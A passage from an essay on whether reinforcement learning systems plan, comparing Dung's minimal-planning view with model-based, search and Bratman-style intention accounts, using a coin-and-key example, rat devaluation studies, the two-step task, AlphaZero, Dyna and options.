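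Dung has more of a problem, because he quotes the whole definition, including the part about prediction, but then says that planning requires sensitivity to instrumental value. A weather-forecasting system trained on past records could meet the definition without having that sensitivity. He might reply that no system scores above zero on planning unless it is at least minimally goal-directed. He says a pocket calculator isn't, because it doesn't continuously seek out or maintain any states, and perhaps a forecasting system is like a calculator. But he also says that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. It isn't clear why a complex forecasting system couldn't have the goal of predicting the weather. The easiest solution would be to drop prediction from the definition, since Dung's argument about instrumental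 value doesn't use it.

### Trained to plan or able to plan

Dung also changes one word of Chan and colleagues' account, so that it concerns what a system is able to do rather than what someone has "designed/trained" it to do. His version suits a comparison that includes animals. He gives scrub jays as an example of minimal planners, though nobody designed or trained them to plan. Chan and colleagues restrict their account to algorithmic systems, and their wording has a practical advantage there, because before anyone uses a system, a regulator can ask what its developers trained it to do.

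A system can meet either version without meeting the other. A Q-learning system trained for cumulative reward can get stuck on the coin if it never explores, and so lack the ability its training was meant to produce. Conversely, Chan and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning isn't the only way to build agents, and they cite work in which foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, could perform planning tasks.

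Dung lists three kinds of evidence about how well a system plans. The first is its algorithm, as with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which simulates how a game might continue. The second is its training, since reinforcement learning "typically" produces sensitivity to instrumental relations. The third is its behaviour, in particular whether it consistently gives up less important short-term goals for long-term ones. For the system that never explores, the training is evidence of planning, but the behaviour is evidence against it. If planning is an ability, the behaviour should carry more weight, and the engineers' use of cumulative reward is only a reason to expect planning.

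*Validity Is What You Need* (2025) makes a related complaint about criteria of agency in general. It describes agents as pursuing goals with less human mediation and more long-term planning, then points out that these criteria are less precise than they look. Companies already use feedback from users to train chatbots by reinforcement learning, so chatbots are already agents by this definition. If such training is also enough for minimal planning, very many products plan, and the label does little to distinguish them. Dung could fairly answer that he measures degrees for this reason.

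In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook uses eight dimensions and cites Dung's as an alternative. One of the eight is *temporal coherence*, the coordination of earlier actions with later ones. Crook applies the eight to a video recommender trained to maximise cumulative watch time, which scores highly on goal-directedness but only low to moderate on temporal coherence.

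Crook grants that the system can generate, evaluate and carry out sequences of recommendations. He marks it down because it has no memory to give it a lasting identity and because it does nothing until a user prompts it. Dung doesn't require a planner to have a lasting identity, and he would count waiting for a prompt as a lack of autonomy rather than a lack of planning. The two may therefore not disagree much about planning, and Crook's score may be only weak evidence against the view that cumulative reward brings planning with it. Crook also describes his scores as rough estimates.

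### From agency to planning

Butlin was looking for the most basic difference between agents and everything else, and didn't offer his theory as an account of planning. He mentions making plans, along with collaborating and reflecting on our motives, as something humans do that doesn't seem essential to agency. When he discusses planning in machines, he means finding the best policy from a model that the programmer has supplied. A program that only does this isn't an agent in his view, because it doesn't learn. DQN is an agent in his terms, although it doesn't plan in this sense.

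The step to planning is therefore Dung's own. He argues that planning requires sensitivity to instrumental value and that the system must have learned this sensitivity. He concludes from this that any system with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value has a minimal capacity to plan. But this doesn't follow, because a condition that is necessary for planning may not be sufficient for it.

A system that has learned to fetch the key because of the box makes two decisions that depend on each other and serve a goal, so it plans to a very small degree under the definition from Chan and colleagues. But this conclusion depends on that definition, which they chose to identify systems that might cause harm. Someone who thinks planning requires more than dependent decisions has been given no reason to accept the definition.

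The view also requires very little. In the coin-and-key world, a Q-learning system needs only four numbers and a rule for updating them. After two passes it prefers the key to the coin because of the box, so it has the sensitivity that Dung considers enough for planning. Yet he also says that even minimal planning depends on a non-trivial degree of intelligence, and that a planner "must understand" that an outcome can be good because of what it makes possible. Four numbers hardly amount to intelligence, and none of them represents the connection between the key and the box.

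Perhaps Dung means "understand" loosely. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing goals to a system whenever this helps predict, understand or control its behaviour, and he could treat understanding the same way. Otherwise he would have to raise the threshold, and some reinforcement learning systems would no longer meet it.

The loose reading fits better with Butlin's later work. According to Sorbonne Université's slides, Butlin holds that ordinary reinforcement learning agents have goals only implicitly, through their reward signals, and that a desire requires much more, including a role in practical reasoning. The slides contrast him with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), who agree that some programs built around language models are agents but think they plausibly have desires too. If Butlin is right, many of Dung's minimal planners don't desire anything, and Dung's talk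 of reaching a "desired state" can't be literal.

A more basic doubt is whether these systems act at all. Wong complains in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) that researchers mostly assume artificial systems can act. He notes that we can tell learned outputs from those caused by a glitch, but that this doesn't show the system is active in a substantial way when it produces the learned ones. Butlin would agree that learning isn't enough, since AlexNet's labels are learned and he doesn't count them as actions. He would have to answer that sensitivity to instrumental value makes the difference, and Wong could reasonably ask why it should.

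Chai and Railton define planning more narrowly. In their list of seven capacities that contribute to agency, they group planning with self-monitoring and define planning as the ability to "formulate and carry out sequences of actions across time" that help a system pursue its goals efficiently. Estimating the value of possible actions, choosing between them and learning from errors are separate capacities on the list. A Q-learning system does all three without formulating a sequence. At the start it compares the value of the key with the value of the coin, and once it has the key it makes a new comparison. Dung's minimal planning would mostly fall under the other capacities on their list.

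Dung recognises a more demanding way of choosing, in which a system represents outcomes and what leads to them, and uses these representations to calculate the value of its actions. But he puts this under goal-directedness rather than planning. R-Max and DQN could therefore get the same score for planning, even though only R-Max works out where its actions lead before it chooses.

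## The view that planning requires a model consulted before acting

Many computer scientists and psychologists would say that R-Max plans and a simple Q-learning system doesn't, because only R-Max uses a model of its environment to choose its actions.

### Planning before acting and planning in the background

Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. They define a model as anything a system can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. A program that simulates rolling a dozen dice and adds them up is a model of the dice, even if it can't give the probability of each total. By this definition, a Q-learning system that learns only from the steps it actually takes doesn't plan. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that other fields use the word "planning" differently, so their definition is more a choice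 of terminology than an argument that nothing else could count.

The definition doesn't specify when the computation happens. In *decision-time planning*, the system uses its model in each state it reaches to choose an action there. At the start of the coin-and-key world, it would simulate taking the coin, which is worth 1, and fetching the key and opening the box, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. It would then fetch the key and could discard the calculation. In *background planning*, the system uses its model ahead of time to improve a table of values or a policy. When it later reaches the start, it only looks up the two values and picks the higher one. A chess program with minutes per move can plan at decision time, while a robot that has to react in milliseconds is better off planning in the background.

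Sutton and Barto count both background planning and decision-time planning as planning. Someone who thinks a planner must work out the consequences of its actions before it acts has a stricter view, and would accept only decision-time planning.

### Habits, goals and reasons

Psychologists similarly distinguish *goal-directed* behaviour from *habits*. Goal-directed behaviour depends on what the animal knows about an action's results and on how much it currently wants them. A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers, whether or not the animal still wants what the response used to bring.

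Pezzulo and Rigoli (2011), in *The value of foresight*, describe how researchers match these two kinds of behaviour with the two kinds of reinforcement learning. The habitual mechanism is model-free and retrieves the stored values of actions that have led to reward in similar situations. The goal-directed mechanism is model-based. It calculates and compares the costs of actions and the values of their outcomes. The two mechanisms compete to control behaviour within the same animal. Habits tend to prevail only in simple environments and after enough experience, while the goal-directed mechanism mostly takes over in new or changing situations.

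Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, gives the same difference philosophical weight. He assumes that agency comes in several forms, and argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form, and that those which search forward through a model are capable of something we may reasonably call "action for reasons". This view is attractive because part of R-Max's calculation corresponds to a reason for fetching the key, namely the prediction that the key leads to a box containing 10, whereas in a Q-learning system we would find only the number 9.

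Acting for reasons isn't necessarily the same as planning, though, and Dung treats them as separate dimensions of agency. To show that a model matters for planning, a defender of the stricter view needs a case in which systems that consult a model before acting choose differently from systems that don't.

### Emptying the box

Suppose a Q-learning system and a model-based system have both mastered the coin-and-key world. Both fetch the key every time, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. The experimenter then empties the box and starts each system in a few episodes already holding the key, so that it opens the box and finds it empty without having fetched the key first. Finally, the experimenter puts each system back at the start.

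The Q-learning system now has an estimate of about 0 for opening the box. But it changes its estimate for an action only after taking that action, and it hasn't fetched the key since the box became empty. Its estimate for fetching the key is still 9, so it does that. With a learning rate of 0.5, each fruitless trip halves the estimate, to 4.5, 2.25, 1.13 and then 0.56, so the system makes four trips before it prefers the coin.

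The model-based system has changed one entry in its table of rewards. At the start, it calculates that fetching the key leads to holding it, and that opening the box now gives a reward of 0. Fetching the key is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the system takes the coin at once.

Both systems had the same new experience, and the Q-learning system learned from it, so it no longer has any reason to open the box once it holds the key. But it stores no connection between the key and the box that would let it use this experience to revise its earlier choice. Sensitivity to instrumental value in Butlin's sense doesn't provide this connection, because it belongs to the learning process, which needs further trips to change that choice.

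A *forward model*, which predicts the next state from an action, also lets a system estimate how well an untried option would turn out, as Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*. For example, a system might first have episodes in which it learns that fetching the key leads to having it, and then episodes that begin with the key, in which it learns that the key opens the box. A Q-learning system would end up with an estimate of 0 for fetching the key, whereas a model-based system can combine the two facts.

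### Changing which box the key opens

A third kind of system stores something between a single value and a full model. The *successor representation* records, for each action, how often the system can expect to be in each future state, with later visits discounted. The system keeps the rewards of those states in a separate list, and multiplies the two together when it has to choose:

value of an action = sum over states of (expected discounted visits × reward of the state)

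Suppose there are now two boxes, a red one containing 10 and an empty blue one, and the key opens the red one. The entry for fetching the key then includes 0.9 visits to the open red box and none to the open blue box. Fetching the key is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as before. If someone empties the red box and the system finds this out by starting with the key, it changes the red box's reward to 0 in its list. The value of fetching the key becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the system takes the coin without searching through a sequence of steps.

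Now suppose that nobody empties the red box, but someone changes the locks so that the key opens the blue box instead. The system again starts a few episodes with the key, learns that using it leads to the blue box, and corrects its expected visits for that action. But its entry for fetching the key still has 0.9 visits to the red box, because the system learns expected visits much as Q-learning learns values, one step back at a time. The red box still has 10 in it, so the system still values fetching the key at 9 and fetches it, even though the key is no longer of any use.

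| System | Red box emptied | Key opens the empty blue box |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Fetches the key | Fetches the key |
| Successor representation | Takes the coin | Fetches the key |
| Search through a model | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |

The successor representation can also go wrong when only rewards change. If someone emptied the red box and put a reward of 10 on dropping the key, the best policy would be to fetch the key and drop it. The system has always opened the box, so its entry for fetching the key includes no visits to the state where it has dropped the key, and it would take the coin instead.

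This makes it harder to say what the stricter view requires. The successor representation predicts something about how the environment will respond to an action, so it arguably fits Sutton and Barto's broad definition of a model. However, it merges the individual steps into one total and can't recalculate that total when a step changes. A system can therefore pass the first test without searching through a model, which affects how we should interpret experiments with animals.

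### Rats and sucrose pellets

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used hungry rats in an early version of the first test. The rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets for 15 minutes, and injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After three such sessions, none of the injected rats would eat the pellets. A day later the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered anything.

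Disconnecting the lever was important because, if pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned to press less by getting something they now disliked, just as a Q-learning system would. With the lever disconnected, the injected rats pressed less than the others from the start, although pressing had never been followed by sickness. The usual explanation, which not every psychologist accepts, is that they combined two pieces of knowledge, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. A rat with something like a successor representation would also press less, since only the value of the outcome had changed.

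Adams later found that practice could remove the effect. He made the pellets unpleasant for rats that had earned 100 of them by pressing and for rats that had earned 500. The first group then pressed much less, while the second pressed about as much as before or slightly more. *Stimulus control of habits* reports a particularly clear case of such a habit. While the pellets were withheld, rats that had been made ill pressed as much as rats that had not. Once pressing delivered pellets again, the rats that had been ill pressed less. They evidently disliked the pellets, but this affected their pressing only after they had experienced the result again. The Q-learning system behaved the same way with the empty box.

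The amount of practice alone doesn't determine whether an action becomes a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 training sessions, and as a group they still pressed less when they had just had some alcohol. Rats formed habits much faster in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where the arrival of the lever marked the start of each trial. They were sensitive to a change in the value of the food after one session, but quickly lost this sensitivity with further training. A prominent cue may make it easier to act without considering the outcome.

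Even a rat that passes the test may be judging outcomes only by what it wants now. Pezzulo and Rigoli point out that standard model-based systems value future outcomes by their present motivation. Someone who orders pie at the start of dinner may make the same mistake, and be too full to enjoy it when it comes. A person who goes to the supermarket on a full stomach has to predict their future hunger as well as what is on the shelves. Pezzulo and Rigoli therefore supplement the model of the world with a model of how hunger and thirst will change. On the stricter view, then, what the model covers matters as well as whether the system has one.

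### People and the two-step task

Experimenters can't easily make people stop wanting money, so they have used a task that continually changes the value of later choices. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 people each played 201 rounds. In each round they first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to screen A 70% of the time and screen B 30% of the time, and the other had these chances reversed. Each screen offered another pair of symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. The payout chances drifted slowly, so the players had to keep learning.

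The informative rounds are those in which a player gets the less likely screen and then wins. For example, the left symbol might usually lead to a pink screen and the right symbol to a blue one. If a model-free learner chooses left, gets blue and wins, it becomes more likely to choose left again, because that choice ended in a reward. After the same round, a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose right, because right is more likely to lead back to blue. If both screens had seemed worth 0.5 and the win raised blue to 0.6, right would now be worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 and left only 0.53.

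The players used both model-free and model-based methods. A win generally made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for a model-free learner, but the effect depended on whether that choice had led to its likely screen, as it would for a model-based learner. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based values. People varied a good deal, with the model-based pattern appearing in ten of the 17 and the model-free pattern in 14.

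The researchers also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine, reflected both model-free and model-based value, although the researchers had expected it to follow only the model-free prediction error. The model-based share was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. This counts against a neat division of the brain into a part that plans and a part that acts from habit.

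A more sophisticated habit could also produce the model-based pattern. Suppose a player's description of the situation includes which screen the last round reached and whether it paid. The payout chances change slowly, so after a win on blue, choosing right tends to pay better than choosing left. A Q-learning system given this description could learn the rule "after a win on blue, choose right" from how often that choice paid. It would then switch after a rare transition, as a model-based learner does, without representing that right usually leads to blue. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to change which screen each symbol leads to and tell the players, so that no practised rule could help them with their next choice.

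*Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment by Gläscher and colleagues that avoids the problem, at least for the first few choices. They taught people where the first choices led, and only then told them what the later states were worth. Nobody could have formed a habit of choosing the rewarding route by that point, so people who chose well from the start must have used what they knew about the transitions. The advantage of model-based control declined quickly once people began playing for rewards.

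The two-step task can also miss planning in people who are able to plan, since they may see little reason to do it there. Computer simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* showed that model-based planning doesn't make choices in the original task any more accurate. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found that patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe were worse than other people at planning in a game of four-in-a-row, where they searched less deeply. But in a version of the two-step task, neither group showed any sign of model-based planning. The healthy players had planned in the board game, so it would be odd to conclude from the two-step task that they couldn't plan.

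### Search in AlphaZero and MuZero

The best-known machine examples of the stricter view are programs that play board games. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its model is the rules of the game. It also has a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. To choose a move, it builds a tree of possible continuations by *Monte Carlo tree search*, repeating the following steps many times.

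1. It starts at the current position and follows moves that are already in the tree. At each position it picks the move with the highest score (the formula is below).
2. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it adds the position and runs the network on it.
3. It passes the network's estimate of the winner back along the path, and updates the average result of every move on the way.

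The score in the first step is:

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average result so far of move a in position s, P(s, a) is the probability the network gave to the move, N(s) is the number of times the search has continued from s, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the move, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. If the search has tried A nine times, with an average result of 0.1, and has not tried B, then A scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 3/10 = 0.34 and B scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The search therefore tries B next, although the network gave it a lower probability.

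At the end of a search, AlphaZero generally plays the move it has tried most often. During training, it also adjusts its network to predict the winner of each game and the proportion of tries that each move received. The network learns to predict the result of a search, and as its predictions improve, so do later searches. This is decision-time planning, but it also improves a stored policy, as background planning does.

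MuZero, a later DeepMind program, does a similar search without access to the rules for the positions it searches. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second part predicts the next hidden state and the reward from a hidden state and an action. A third part estimates the value and the probabilities of the actions from a hidden state. MuZero can then search from one hidden state to the next. Training adjusts all three parts together to make the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities accurate, but doesn't require the hidden states to describe the board or screen. In the coin-and-key world, the hidden state for holding the key would need to lead to a predicted reward of 10 for opening the box, but it could leave out the key's colour.

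TD-Gammon, an older program, shows what search contributes. It learned to estimate the value of backgammon positions by temporal-difference learning from games against itself, then used those values in a short search before each move. Gerald Tesauro, who created it, found that deeper searches produced better moves but took longer. In the few seconds it had per move, TD-Gammon could only search selectively a few steps ahead, but its choices still improved significantly. The learned values were the same with or without the search, so the improvement came from consulting the model. In Go, Monte Carlo tree search was largely responsible for programs improving from a weak amateur level in 2005 to a grandmaster level in 2015.

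### Where the search stops

Defenders of the weaker view can reply that search doesn't replace learned values. AlphaZero almost never searches to the end of a game. Where its search stops, it relies on its network's estimate of who will win, which was learned from the results of earlier games. The same is true of MuZero and TD-Gammon.

This affects the test with the box. Suppose the reward of 10 comes ten steps after fetching the key, so fetching it is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.49. The system then visits only the last step and learns that the box is empty. If it searches five steps ahead, it stops at a state whose stored value is still 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. Discounting this back to the start gives 3.49 again, and the system fetches the key. It has a correct model and consults it before acting, but it makes the same mistake as Q-learning because its search stops before it reaches the empty box.

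Sutton and Barto show that a program can carry out a deep search as a series of one-step updates like those of Q-learning, starting from the farthest situations and working back. They think the search is effective because it concentrates these updates on the situations that are about to come up. Learning and planning would then differ mainly in whether the steps are real or simulated.

Their *Dyna* design combines both. After each real step, a Dyna system updates its estimates by Q-learning and records what happened. These records serve as a simple model. The system then picks some earlier situations and actions at random, looks up their recorded results and applies the same update to these replayed steps. Sutton and Barto tried this in a maze with 47 positions. Without replay, the system needed about 25 episodes to find a nearly optimal route. With five replayed steps for each real step,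 it needed about five episodes, and with 50 it needed three.

A Dyna system can pass the test with the empty box without looking ahead when it chooses. Once it has learned that opening the box is worth 0, each replay of fetching the key halves that action's estimated value, so four replays bring the estimate from 9 to below the value of the coin. If the system picks evenly among the four actions in the coin-and-key world, this takes 16 replayed steps on average. It therefore takes the coin if the experimenter lets it rest between the box and the start, and otherwise fetches the key. It can also pass the test with the changed locks, because it replays the new transition. We therefore can't tell from the behaviour whether the system consulted its model just before acting or some time earlier.

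More recent agents rely heavily on this kind of background planning. Dreamer, for example, learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined sequences inside that model. These sequences are only about 15 steps long in the published versions, and a learned value estimate stands in for what would follow. Dreamer then acts directly from the policy, without searching. DQN is harder to classify. Researchers call it model-free, but it too learns by replaying records of earlier steps. Unlike the simple Dyna system, it keeps old records of the full box alongside new records of the empty one until its memory fills, so it would adjust more slowly.

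A wrong model can also make a planner perform worse than a simpler system that happens to explore. In another maze, Sutton and Barto opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, and the Dyna system never found it. Its model contained no shortcut, and replaying the model strengthened its preference for the old route. They fixed this by adding a bonus for actions that the system hadn't tried for a long time.

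These replies weaken the claim that planning has to happen just before acting. It would be strange to say that a system plans if it does a calculation at the last moment, but not if it does the same calculation the night before. But the replies don't show that sensitivity to instrumental value is enough for planning. A Q-learning system with no model and no replay keeps fetching the key however long it rests, because nothing it has stored connects the key to the box. Butlin can still call it an agent, since his account of agency concerns how it came to fetch the key. If planning includes adjusting an early choice in response to new information about a later one, the system needs a way to do this without repeating the journey. A model can provide this at the moment of choice or beforehand, to an extent that depends on the depth of the search or the amount of replay. Planning could then still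 come in degrees, as Dung wants, but the simplest reinforcement learners would not plan at all.

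## The view that planning means settling later choices in advance

R-Max takes only the first action in the best sequence it finds. Once it has the key, it searches again, and its earlier results about the box don't affect what it does next. On the view that planning means settling later choices in advance, R-Max looks ahead but has no plan, because it never chooses anything beyond its next action.

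### Bratman's theory of intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) developed the most influential version of this view in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. He treats intentions as the elements of plans, and an intention about the future as a commitment rather than just a wish. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the example of someone who plans to attend a meeting. She doesn't keep asking herself whether to go, because someone who has formed an intention tends not to reconsider it. She ignores options that would make her miss the meeting and starts working out how to get there on time.

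Plans can leave a lot open. Someone might decide to buy a book without choosing a route to the shop or a way to pay. She could then spend all her cash at lunch and still follow her plan by using a card, but not if she had planned to pay in cash. She has to fill in the missing steps before she needs them, and she can still reconsider the plan if something important changes.

On this view, earlier choices affect later ones directly, as well as through the state they lead to. In a Markov decision process, it makes no difference whether a system fetched the key on purpose or picked it up by accident. For Bratman it does, because only a system that fetched the key on purpose has already decided what to do with it. Adding this decision to the state wouldn't change what is in the box or where any action leads. A system that always weighed rewards the same way and could compare its options instantly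 would do just as well without remembering what it had decided.

Bratman asks, "Why don't we just cross our bridges when we come to them?" Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, attributes to him two reasons for deciding in advance. We don't always have time to deliberate, and intentions help us organise our actions over time and with other people. For example, a friend can arrange a van for the contents of the box only if she can count on us to open it.

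Makowski also describes Bratman's snowball effect, in which acting on an intention changes the world so that it makes more sense to continue. Fetching the key has this effect because it leaves the box one step away and the coin out of reach. But a system without intentions would respond to that change too. To show that commitment itself matters, Bratman needs cases in which an agent that reconsiders at every step does worse than one that keeps its intention.

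### When preferences reverse

Suppose a system is walking towards a box that contains a reward of 10. Three steps before the box it will pass a coin, this time worth 5, and it can have only one of them. Suppose also that it uses *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls steeply over the first few steps of delay and more gradually after that:

value = reward / (1 + delay)

| Steps to the coin | Value of the coin (5) | Value of the box (10) |
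|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The system sets out for the box, but when it reaches the coin it prefers the coin by two to one. It hasn't learned anything new, and the rewards haven't changed. If it chooses again at each step, it will never reach the box.

This can't happen with exponential discounting, which uses a constant factor γ. The box is then worth 2γ³ times as much as the coin, however far away they both are. At γ = 0.9 this ratio is 1.46, so the system walks past the coin. At γ = 0.7 it is 0.69, so the system prefers the coin from the beginning. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) showed that someone who keeps re-evaluating a plan will in general stick to it only if they discount at a constant rate. An agent that discounts exponentially therefore doesn't need commitment to prevent this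 kind of reversal.

Many people and animals apparently reverse their preferences. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both became shorter. Ainslie (2015) notes that whether people do this depends on the reward. They didn't with small sums of money paid during a single session, but they did with relief from a loud noise and with money offered over weeks or months.

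Strotz describes two strategies for someone who expects to change their mind. They can limit their future choices, as Odysseus does when he has his crew tie him up, or they can pick the best plan that they will actually follow. Ainslie cites experiments in which pigeons and rats learned to use the first strategy, through a device whose only effect was to prevent a later change of preference. But such a device changes the state by removing the tempting option, whereas an intention is supposed to work while the option is still there.

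Ainslie suggests one way that it could. A person may treat the present choice as a test case for similar future choices. Suppose the system is one step from the coin, which is worth 2.5 to it, while the box is worth 2. If it expects to face the same choice every ten steps, and to choose the same way each time, it can add up the values of this choice and the next three. The four coins come to 3.30 and the four boxes to 3.35, so it walks past the coin to the box. Under exponential discounting, adding up the values would make no difference, because the ratio of the coin's value to the box's would be the same for every choice.

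Philosophers and economists disagree about whether an agent *should* stick to its earlier decision. Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan merely because it used to be the best one. *Agency and time* (Ferrero, 2022) summarises some replies. Richard Holton holds that the point of a resolution is to avoid reconsidering under temptation. Bratman allows that an agent may reconsider, but thinks it can still resist by recognising that its new preference is temporary. Chrisoula Andreou asks why the values of an earlier self should take priority over those of the present one. Bratman's answer seems reasonable for the walk to the box, where the system prefers the coin only during the last step or two before reaching it. It would be less convincing if the change in preference were permanent.

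### When deliberation takes time

An agent with stable preferences may still be better off not reconsidering its plan. Bratman and colleagues imagine Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and plans to fix a faulty screen by replacing its tube. In one version, Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast off. Turning it up is so much cheaper than replacing the tube that Rosie should reconsider. In another, Rosie finds a spare tube that is slightly better than the one it brought, but comparing the two would take time it needs for other jobs, so it does better overall by fitting the one it brought.

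Their design for such an agent includes a *filter*, which discards options that conflict with the agent's plans, and an *override*, which picks out conflicting options worth reconsidering. Suppose a system has the key and someone offers to buy it for 10.3. If working out whether to sell would take time worth 0.5, the system should ignore the offer and collect the 10 in the box, but it should reconsider if the offer were 15. The override has to distinguish these offers without doing the full calculation, or it would save no time.

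Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can check with almost no effort, such as the price offered for the key. This check will sometimes be wrong, for example if the buyer can't pay, but Cariani points out that a check that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

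How firmly an agent should hold to its plans depends on its environment. Makowski thinks that Bratman puts too much weight on keeping intentions, and adds a requirement that plans be flexible enough for the agent's environment. The need for a filter also depends on computing power. Cariani accepts that an agent could deliberate from scratch every time when deliberation requires little enough computation for the task, but he doubts that this holds for open-ended tasks such as finishing a partly written script.

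### Options in reinforcement learning

The nearest thing to an intention in reinforcement learning is an *option*, a course of action that can last for several steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three components. In the coin-and-key world, an option for getting what is in the box would have:

- *a starting condition*: the system is at the start
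- *a policy*: fetch the key, then open the box
- *a stopping condition*: stop once the box is open.

Suppose there is another option, to fetch the key and drop it. A system holding the key would open the box under one option and drop the key under the other. Its action would depend on its earlier choice as well as its state, much as Bratman requires.

A system can learn the value of an option with a version of Q-learning that waits until the option ends:

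Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here o is the option, k is the number of steps it took, r is the discounted reward collected on the way, and s′ is the state where it stopped. For the box option, r is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and no further reward follows. With α at 0.5, the option's estimated value rises from 0 to 4.5 after one pass, while ordinary Q-learning's estimate for fetching the key is still 0.

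Options can also reduce the computation needed to plan with a model. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms, with options for walking to each doorway and a goal in one of the doorways. After two rounds of updates using these options, the system had accurate values for every square. With single steps, most squares still had a value of 0. Sutton and colleagues caution that options can increase computation instead.

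A system that always completes an option once it has started can miss better opportunities. Suppose that half the time, when the system has fetched the key, a buyer offers 15 for it. Always completing the box option is worth 9 from the start, while interrupting it to sell whenever there is a buyer is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 10) = 11.25. Sutton and colleagues proved more generally that if a system knows the values of its options and interrupts one whenever switching has a higher value, its expected return is never lower than if it had carried on. In one of their navigation tasks, a system took 600 steps to reach the goal when it walked all the way to each landmark and 474 when it could interrupt. The best possible route took 425.

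The theorem fits Bratman's view fairly well, even though it looks like an argument against commitment, because commitment helps when the theorem's assumptions fail. The proof assumes exponential discounting and ignores the time the system spends comparing options. If the system discounted hyperbolically, it would interrupt its walk to the box when it reached the coin, which would be a mistake by its own earlier standards. If comparing options took a lot of time, as it did for Rosie, checking at every step could lose more than it gained.

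An option still falls short of a plan in Bratman's sense. Its policy already gives an action for every state in which the option might continue, so the system has no means left to work out. An option that chooses among other options comes closer because it can leave the details for later. But the definition doesn't require the system to check that option against its other plans.

### Whether simulation can replace intentions

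*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference paper, uses reinforcement learning to challenge Bratman. It attributes to him the claims that forming an intention ends deliberation, comes before planning, and turns an agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The paper defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. Under this definition, planning is a form of deliberation, so an intention can't come before it, and the agent chooses means and ends together. In such a simulation, fetching the key has a value of 9 only because the simulation includes opening the box. As evidence, the paper cites people's choices in multi-stage tasks, such as the two-step task.

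Bratman could accept this evidence, because it shows that people look ahead when they make their first choice but doesn't show that they leave the next one open. He could also reply that people often adopt a goal before they have simulated any complete way of reaching it, like the person who decides to buy a book and works out later how to pay. The paper uses "planning" for the thinking that leads to a decision, while the planning Bratman means here comes after it. People may well use simulation for both kinds of planning.

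*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, from the same conference, takes Bratman's side. Its example is someone who must do something costly before Friday and could put it off on any day from Monday to Thursday, though each delay increases the risk that something will prevent it. It cites psychological studies in which people in such situations planned to act early in the week and did so. The paper considers three explanations from reinforcement learning and finds none of them satisfactory:

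- People who act on Monday show by doing so that the task wasn't really costly for them.
- The growing risk makes it too expensive to wait.
- People simulate the early action beforehand, which lets them join its steps into a single unit.

The claim that the task wasn't a burden is weak, because we could say the same about whatever someone did. The risk explanation is better, but it depends on how the person discounts the future. Suppose the effort counts as a loss of 2, the reward on Friday is worth 10, and each day's delay brings a 5% chance that the task becomes impossible.

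| Discounting and point of view | Value of acting on Monday | Value of acting on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (γ = 0.9 per day), on Monday | 4.56 | 4.38 |
| Hyperbolic, a week before Monday | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Hyperbolic, on Monday | 0 | 1.29 |

The risk is enough to make the exponential discounter act on Monday. The hyperbolic discounter would also choose Monday a week in advance, but when Monday comes, they would rather wait until Thursday, so to act then they would need something besides a correct estimate of the risk.

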